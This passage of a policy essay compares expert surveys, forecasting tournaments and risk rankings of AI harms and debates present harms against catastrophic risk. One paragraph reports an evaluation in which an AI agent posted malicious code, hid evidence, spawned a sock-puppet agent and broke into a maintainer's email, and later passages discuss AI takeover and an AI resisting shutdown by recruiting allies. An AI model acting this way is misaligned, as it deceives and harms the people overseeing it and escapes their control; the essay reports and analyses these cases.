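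The published figures are therefore compatible with a probability of any AI catastrophe from about one in five to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues would have had to ask a separate question to get that probability. They did not ask one, and they warn readers not to infer that the probability is high.

### A different question gives a different order

The researchers also asked the panel to choose, this time from the whole list, up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years.

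| Top concern | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If each expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen any given risk. Only about twice that share chose the leading risk, so nearly three quarters left it out of their top three. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five, and two risks to public debate replaced them.

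Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, had the largest gap between its two rankings, at 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity. One reason may be that the severity scale has no column for psychological harm, so a person who stops seeing friends because of a chatbot barely registers on it. Another may be that only specialists in overreliance rated its severity, while all respondents could name it as a concern, including those who had only read alarming stories about it. The study can't separate these explanations, so the low severity rank doesn't show that companion chatbots pose little risk.

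Public accounts of the study changed the order again. The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, listed governance failure among the experts' top priorities. Governance failure was not in the experts' top five by severity or their top five concerns, although they gave it about a 14% chance of leading to catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire the skills to make dangerous weapons or do large-scale damage "that could kill millions". The experts' figure also includes outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a $100 billion loss.

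### Who is exposed and who should act

Vulnerability to these risks also varies widely between industries, which a single list doesn't show. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, and found information, finance and national security the most exposed overall. Banks were especially vulnerable to fraud. Health care was highly vulnerable to overreliance, loss of privacy and discrimination, because a medical error can hurt a patient immediately, so a hospital has good reason to rank overreliance much higher than 20th.

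The panel agreed more about responsibility than about severity. It considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable groups for nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for fixing the problems to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard, because a developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the burden itself while most of the benefit goes to other people. If they are right, a developer that ranks risks by its own losses will tend to rank many of these harms too low.

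### How far to trust the panel

The researchers emailed experts they had identified, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they could track through the first two channels, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours answering questions about its dangers. Specialists in one danger may also worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists supplied all the severity ratings. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

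The experts' typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm. They disagreed most sharply over how many points to give to catastrophe, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. The study reports means, so a worried minority can raise its figures a great deal. If 80 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 85%, the mean is 21%, which none of them chose, while the median (the middle answer) is 5%.

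The ratings are also dated. The panel finished in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and about ten months before OpenAI concluded that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. At the time, some panellists were still arguing over whether AI systems could pursue their own goals. A new round of ratings might well produce a different order.

The study is still reasonable evidence that informed people take a wide range of AI risks seriously, and that weapons and dangerous capabilities belong near the top of the ranking. Its percentages deserve less weight because the panellists did not have a record of accurate predictions.

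### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", generalists who had predicted short-term events unusually well. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

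Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. Here, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
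| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. Specialists and superforecasters also disagree about biological risk. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biology specialist put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%, although very few biology specialists took part.

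Even the AI specialists' 0.35% by 2030 is far below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Most of the difference could come from the questions, so both estimates may be reasonable. The tournament's threshold for deaths was about 800 times the Delphi panel's, and the panel also counted financial and political disasters. The tournament reported medians, which a worried minority can't raise as it can a mean. It also took place before ChatGPT came out.

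Changing the severity threshold can also reverse how a single group ranks two risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was much more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). This makes sense if a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, while a hostile AI might keep looking for them.

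Hadshar also reports that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. But in the survey after the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons. They probably thought AI needed less money in total than nuclear risk but had received too little so far, so they could rank AI second as a danger and still give it the most additional funding.

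### Who was right so far?

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI specialists, the best fifth, only five people, put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the specialists as a whole. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whose opinions they may already have known.

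Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong.

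Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions and finds that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but that both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

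This is weak evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. It is relevant because some of their doubts were about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, but the institute found no significant link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Someone who was wrong about mathematics contests could also still be right that killing 800 million people is very hard. Anyone ranking AI against other threats should try both groups' figures. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons at 4%, so AI ranks below them using the superforecasters' 2.13% and above them using the specialists' 12%.

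### Forecasts from 2026

The two groups now seem to agree more closely on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June. It asked them how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

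| Group | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% |
| AI experts | 62% |
| General public | 35% |

This time the superforecasters were the more worried group, and they also expect faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. This doesn't show that the old disagreement is over, because an accident that kills 50 people is very different from a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

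The public's lower figure goes against the common assumption that ordinary people are more alarmed about AI than experts are. The figure may be lower because the public expects AI to improve more slowly, and so has less reason to expect it to do great damage by 2050. In the earlier tournament, educated members of the public were much less accurate than the other participants on the short-term questions. That is a reason to discount the public's probabilities, but not its views on which harms matter most, which the survey question did not cover.

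Forecasters most often expected harm of this size to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. In the Delphi study, unreliable AI was not among the five most severe risks. The different thresholds could explain this, since a faulty control system could easily kill 50 people but is unlikely to kill a million.

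The new survey also casts some doubt on the Delphi percentages. Its experts gave a 50% chance that a harm event, if one happens by 2050, would come by 2035. They gave a 25% chance for 2031, and if that figure carries the same condition, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance, 21.5%, that a single risk, dangerous capabilities, would do much greater harm by 2030. The Delphi figure includes gradual damage and harm to political life, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap probably also reflects the use of means and the choice of panel.

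Rankings also depend on how fast AI improves. The institute described a future of slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The figures are the experts' medians.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | About 1.5 times |
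| AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 times |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 times |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 times |

Rapid AI progress worsens both kinds of harm, but it increases catastrophic harm by a much larger factor than criminal harm. Two analysts with the same values could therefore disagree about which deserves more funding because one expects faster progress. The expected speed of progress also changes how AI compares with other threats. The median expert attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid.

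### Two years or ten

AI's place in a risk ranking can depend heavily on the period the ranking covers. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, universities and civil society, who judged many kinds of risk over two years and over ten.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
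| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Inequality | 7 | 7 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and trade wars) | 1 | 19 |

AI rises 25 places, from 30th in the two-year ranking to 5th in the ten-year ranking. The question asked respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, so the rise does not simply mean that they expected AI disasters to become more likely. A separate question asked which single risk was most likely to set off a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, chosen by 4% of respondents.

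The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may have ranked low on the two-year horizon because respondents saw its harms as still distant, or because they counted those harms under other headings, such as misinformation or armed conflict. The second explanation is plausible, because a faked election video could count as either AI or misinformation. If so, an official who looked only at the AI row would underestimate how much respondents worried about harms from AI.

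The superforecasters' answers in 2022 followed a similar pattern. They considered a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only about 2.5 times as likely by 2050 and less than twice as likely by 2100. A finance ministry that plans two years ahead could reasonably put AI near the bottom of its list, while a science ministry that plans ten years ahead could put it near the top. But if a safeguard takes eight years to build, the finance ministry would have to start paying for it while AI was still near the bottom of its list.

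## Whether harms happening now or possible catastrophes should come first

The public argument over AI's risks is about which harms to address first, as well as how far ahead to plan. One camp wants governments to start with harms that people already suffer, such as fraud, surveillance and biased decisions. The other gives priority to existential risks, which are disasters that could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

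The argument intensified in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and critics responded almost immediately.

### The case for starting with present harms

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They considered pandemics and nuclear war urgent because the world was still in a pandemic and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They also argued that industry leaders among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

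Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute had pointed out that experts had been warning for years about AI risks that were "real and here now". Nobody has to forecast a harm that is already happening. Its victims can complain, give evidence and claim compensation, and a government can later ask them whether a remedy worked. This is a good reason to expect better evidence about present harms, but a weaker reason to give their victims' losses more weight, because the people who would die in a pandemic would be just as real.

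Another reason to put present harms first is that some already have remedies. Banks, for example, know how to hold a suspicious payment. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) ranks risks by the evidence for them and by how much people can do about them.

| Risk | Level | Evidence, as of November 2025 | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Observable | Documented | High |
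| Amplified bias | Observable | Measured | Medium |
| Concentration of power | Observable | Quantified | Low |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Speculative | Hypothetical | Near zero |
| AI that keeps improving itself | Speculative | Unobserved | Currently intractable |

El Louadi wants governments to concentrate on the observable risks. But observable harms can still be hard to fix, and the table gives concentration of power a low score for tractability. The high score for job displacement seems too high, because economists still disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate.

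*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, makes a more political case. According to the AI Now Institute's extract, it argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objects that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

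The complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms is still common. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, November 2026) reports this view from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) names data centres and military AI as harms that people overlook while technology executives get rich. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither camp describes the harms of AI in poorer countries well. Disinformation campaigns were already a problem in Kenya before large language models existed.

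### Are estimates of catastrophe good enough for policy?

The most detailed objection to putting catastrophes first is that estimates of their probability are unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is to use past cases, but human extinction from AI has no base rate. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are possible comparisons, but they provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at almost everything) or lose control of it.

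A good theory can help estimate a risk when there are no past cases to count. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate the frequency of large ones, and physics helps them work out the damage. AI risk depends on technical progress and on politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

Estimates of AI's catastrophic risks rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

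Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can establish a good track record in forecasting very rare events, which might otherwise show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does too, except that he never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Being 95% sure that the first gets the better score would still take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

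These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, with probabilities anywhere from 0 to 100%, so luck hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. Comparing forecasters on rare events in general is therefore easier than these totals suggest, but someone who is good at forecasting rare floods might still be bad at forecasting AI.

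Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as research, and accept that they may help companies, but they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They say a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, might do this.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their essay, Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who was right about AI progress. Forecasts of progress can be checked this way, but in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no significant link to beliefs about long-term risk.

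Price has a better answer, based on the consequences of being wrong. Emergency doctors investigate many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be nothing, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go to protect innocent ones. Price treats catastrophic AI risk like a suspected heart attack, so anyone who wants to dismiss it has the heavier burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor reason more like a court, because restrictions on AI would burden people who have done nothing wrong.

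The two standards suit different measures. Under the doctor's standard, a government can fund research on a possible catastrophe or stockpile masks, since these precautions take away nobody's freedom. The government should have stronger evidence before it bans a product. Neither standard determines how much of the budget should go to catastrophes, because a risk can be worth taking seriously without being the most important one.

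Price also notes that people often have to act on rough probabilities. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers later put the real risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had no large trials to settle the matter but still had to decide whether to launch.

### The case for starting with catastrophes

The main arguments for putting catastrophes first are their scale and permanence. A government that chooses a poor policy on fraud can try another, and banks can refund some of the victims. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could try again. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that if superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

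There may also be little time. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano considers the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. In the interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he warns that it would be hard for humanity to recover.

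Christiano based part of the warning on behaviour that testers had already seen. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. The incident shows that AI systems can deceive people who stand in the way of a task, which is an important step in many takeover scenarios. It doesn't directly contradict El Louadi's table, because the agent was not a superintelligence.

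The 10% figure is still one person's judgement, and all of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to it. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress was rapid. A takeover would not necessarily kill that many people, which may explain some of the difference.

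A sceptic can discount Christiano's 10% estimate heavily without making the risk negligible. A reader who gives it a one-in-twenty chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, still arrives at a 0.5% chance of a takeover in the next year. That is 50 times the yearly risk of death that the British nuclear industry treats as unacceptable, and a takeover would affect everyone.

### What is left of "near-term" and "long-term"

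The labels "near term" and "long term", often used for the two camps' concerns, do not fit Christiano's timescale. A takeover within three years could come during the current term of many elected governments, while the slow rise in inequality in the invented case might take decades.

Shorter timescales also weaken a common economic reason for ranking catastrophes lower. Economists usually discount future losses, counting a dollar lost later as less than a dollar lost today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $2 trillion loss in 80 years is equivalent to losing about $40 billion today, while the same loss in three years is equivalent to losing about $1.7 trillion.

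Christiano's position also partly meets the challenge that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan set in 2023. Christiano would leave the data centres running but wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and overtake it. Christiano admits that few people share this view.

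Some advice depends on catastrophe being distant. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, while making sure they understood the existential ones. This is reasonable if existential risks are decades away, but a takeover that might happen next year would also be urgent.

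The remaining difference between the camps is mainly about evidence. In the invented case, the fraud is well documented and the pandemic is uncertain, whichever comes first. "Documented" and "uncertain" would be more accurate labels than "near-term" and "long-term", and would make it clearer that an uncertain harm might become a documented one very quickly.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

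Critics such as Mollick and Lennard claim that warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

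Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

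The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | First measured | Repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, as expected. If they had also distracted people from other harms, the figures in the other three rows would be negative, but only one is. That figure, −0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The result of that experiment has a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any true reduction is probably small.

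In the third experiment, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. These ratings probably do not measure severity the way a risk analyst would, since a threat to humanity's existence scored about the same as job losses.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or unemployment, but participants read the headlines only once, so the experiments cannot show the effect of years of exposure. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the article's main results cover only three.

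Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They take the study as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present harms, but consider the effects on funding, regulators and the public agenda an open question. Hoes also makes a weaker claim than the one in the study's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

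### Does it distract institutions?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the claim about institutions as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on companies and politicians, and the second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

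| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent, but probably because they already had money and power |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence, and frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation |
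| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws and orders also cover present harms |

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence for the last row includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. That veto is weaker evidence now, because California has since adopted SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park emphasised existential risks, but they consider this natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming instead of local air pollution.

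They also reject the second premise as a general rule. Attention to one danger of AI can increase attention to others. They cite Google searches and grants as signs that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about a takeover may think this achieves little.

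This analysis shows only that the critics have not proved their case, so they could still be right. ChatGPT is a plausible explanation for the rise in investment, but nobody has measured how much the warnings added to it. The evidence covers only a year or two, and one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. A stronger test would track budgets, staff and committee hours over many years and compare them with an estimate of what they would have been without the warnings.

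The second complaint from *Nature*'s editors also holds up better than the claim about distraction. Even if executives draw no attention away from present harms, they might still have too much influence over how governments deal with those harms.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may introduce measures that don't work, or even do harm, and then find them hard to remove. But AI may cause harm before they act if they wait for conclusive evidence.

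The dilemma is worst for catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but evidence about more advanced AI often comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Conclusions can also become outdated quickly. Their February 2026 review, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, but nine months later Christiano warned of a meaningful risk within a year.

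Waiting is sensible if the evidence will arrive before the harm does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspected danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cost $2 trillion if it struck. Precautions cost $5 billion a year and would prevent the whole loss, and conclusive evidence will arrive in one year. If *q* is the chance that a real danger strikes during that year, acting now is worthwhile when:

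10% × *q* × $2 trillion > $5 billion

This is true whenever *q* is above 2.5%, so the government should wait only if it is fairly confident that the danger is more than a year away.

The answer changes if bad laws are hard to remove. Suppose unnecessary precautions would remain in force for ten years. Acting now then costs $5 billion for the first year, plus a 90% chance of wasting another $45 billion, for an expected total of $45.5 billion. The government should act only if *q* is above about 23%. Putting an expiry date in the law makes early action much easier to justify, because it brings the threshold back towards 2.5%.

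Precautions also take time to prepare. Christiano estimates that AI companies would need at least several months, and possibly six to twelve, to fix their security. If a takeover were a year away, a government that waited eight months for better evidence might leave companies too little time.

Waiting does less damage and provides more information when dealing with present harms than with possible catastrophes. A bank can test two fraud warnings on different customers for three months and adopt the better one, but nobody can run the same kind of trial on an AI takeover. If a warning would cut the hypothetical $20 billion of annual fraud by 5%, a three-month delay costs $250 million.

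Some people think waiting is safe because humans could still stop a dangerous AI late in its development. In Noema in 2023, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips until the economy was fully automated, so people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system with superhuman skill at planning and persuasion could probably get around such obstacles. They have more confidence in intervening earlier, such as when deciding whether to build the system.

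Christiano gives a reason to doubt that people would recognise a late opportunity. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between the public, companies and governments. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power.

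### How present harms could lead to catastrophes

Christiano's scenario would be more likely in a society where people already distrust the news and their government. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes such problems as risk factors. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, though it may not be a catastrophe itself. War between major powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

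Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could lead to catastrophe. The belief that countries are in an AI race can discourage cooperation and encourage developers to neglect safety. Large technology companies can also become hard for governments to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

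These routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much each adds to the risk. That amount matters for ranking. Suppose a programme against disinformation made the public slightly more likely to follow health advice, which lowered the yearly chance of the invented $2 trillion pandemic from 1% to 0.99%. That would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, a useful addition to the programme's other benefits. If a programme aimed directly at the pandemic lowered the chance to 0.9%, it would prevent ten times as much.

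The same safeguards can sometimes reduce both kinds of harm. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues also think that focusing on present concerns could counter longer-term dangers, because a flawed and fairly simple AI in a nuclear weapons system could kill millions of people. Better security at AI companies, for example, would make it harder for criminals to steal a model for fraud and for a hostile state to steal one for weapons.

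Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by a stronger version of this view, which holds that governments need not spend much on takeover scenarios because human failings such as carelessness and greed cause most AI dangers and are worth tackling anyway. Somebody has to study takeovers to know which failings could lead to one. Teaching office workers to check a chatbot's answers, for example, would reduce everyday errors but would do little to stop an AI system from hiding its behaviour.

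### Where the two compete

Even with shared safeguards, skilled testers and parliamentary time are limited. A specialist who spends an hour testing a model's knowledge of viruses cannot spend that hour testing it for bias. The present harms that Lennard names also need different remedies from a takeover. Christiano's pause on improving algorithms would not reduce a data centre's use of electricity, and a law on data centres would not stop anyone from stealing a model.

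Some measures against one kind of harm make the other worse. A company could look for people planning a biological attack by reading every customer's conversations, but a government could use the same surveillance system against its critics. Banning powerful open models might keep them away from terrorists, but it would give more power to the few companies that sell access to closed models. Conversely, publishing a model openly so that outside researchers can study its biases would let other people remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall it.

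In these cases, a government can't avoid the choice by calling both kinds of harm a priority. It can still design the measure to reduce the conflict. For example, it could limit the search for planned attacks to requests about a short list of dangerous pathogens, require a court order before anyone identifies a customer, and give outside researchers supervised access to a model instead of a public copy.

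## How the choice of priorities shapes law, institutions and testing

Governments rarely publish a ranking of AI harms, but they usually reveal one through other decisions, such as which words to delete from a guideline or which dangers a state laboratory should test for. Those decisions then affect what companies must report, what researchers are paid to study and, a few years later, which risks there is evidence for.

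### Deletions from the US framework

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. One of the many tasks the White House set was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

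A March 2026 update (NIST, 2026) lists this task alongside several others from the same plan. NIST was also to keep its national security evaluations up to date, write standards for high-security data centres, and test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. National security and competition with China had become higher priorities, while the three deleted topics were no longer to be priorities at all.

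In August 2026, more than a year after the order, NIST still described the revision as in progress. Until it appears, organisations have the 2023 text, which includes the rule on when to stop and a warning that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes.

The deletions may matter less than they seem to. NIST's notice mentions only version 1.0 of the framework, and misinformation and environmental effects have their own entries in the separate Generative AI Profile. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* points out that anti-discrimination statutes still apply to AI, so an employer whose hiring model rejects older applicants can lose in court regardless of what NIST publishes.

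Losing the reference to diversity may matter most. Under the 2023 framework, a team with varied backgrounds and expertise should inform decisions about finding, measuring and managing risks. Such a team is more likely to notice, for example, that a speech recogniser fails on certain accents. If companies drop the practice along with the wording, some harms may never get onto their lists of risks.

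NIST has meanwhile continued its work on security. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on AI agents and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December. A company that consulted NIST that month would have found new advice on protecting an agent from hackers, but the text on unequal treatment was three years old and NIST was under orders to change it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the draft updates an existing guide and the framework revision is politically delicate.

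### Two institutes change their names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study everything from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would prioritise weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on criminal uses such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

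Fraud and child abuse are present harms, so this is not a victory for catastrophic risks over present harms, though critics could easily read it that way. Most of the harms that moved up have a culprit whom the police or an army could try to stop, while bias and inequality usually do not. In the invented case, the new remit would cover the pandemic and the fraud but not the rise in inequality.

The institute also kept some work that does not fit its new name. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey in which about a third of participants had used AI for emotional support or social contact.

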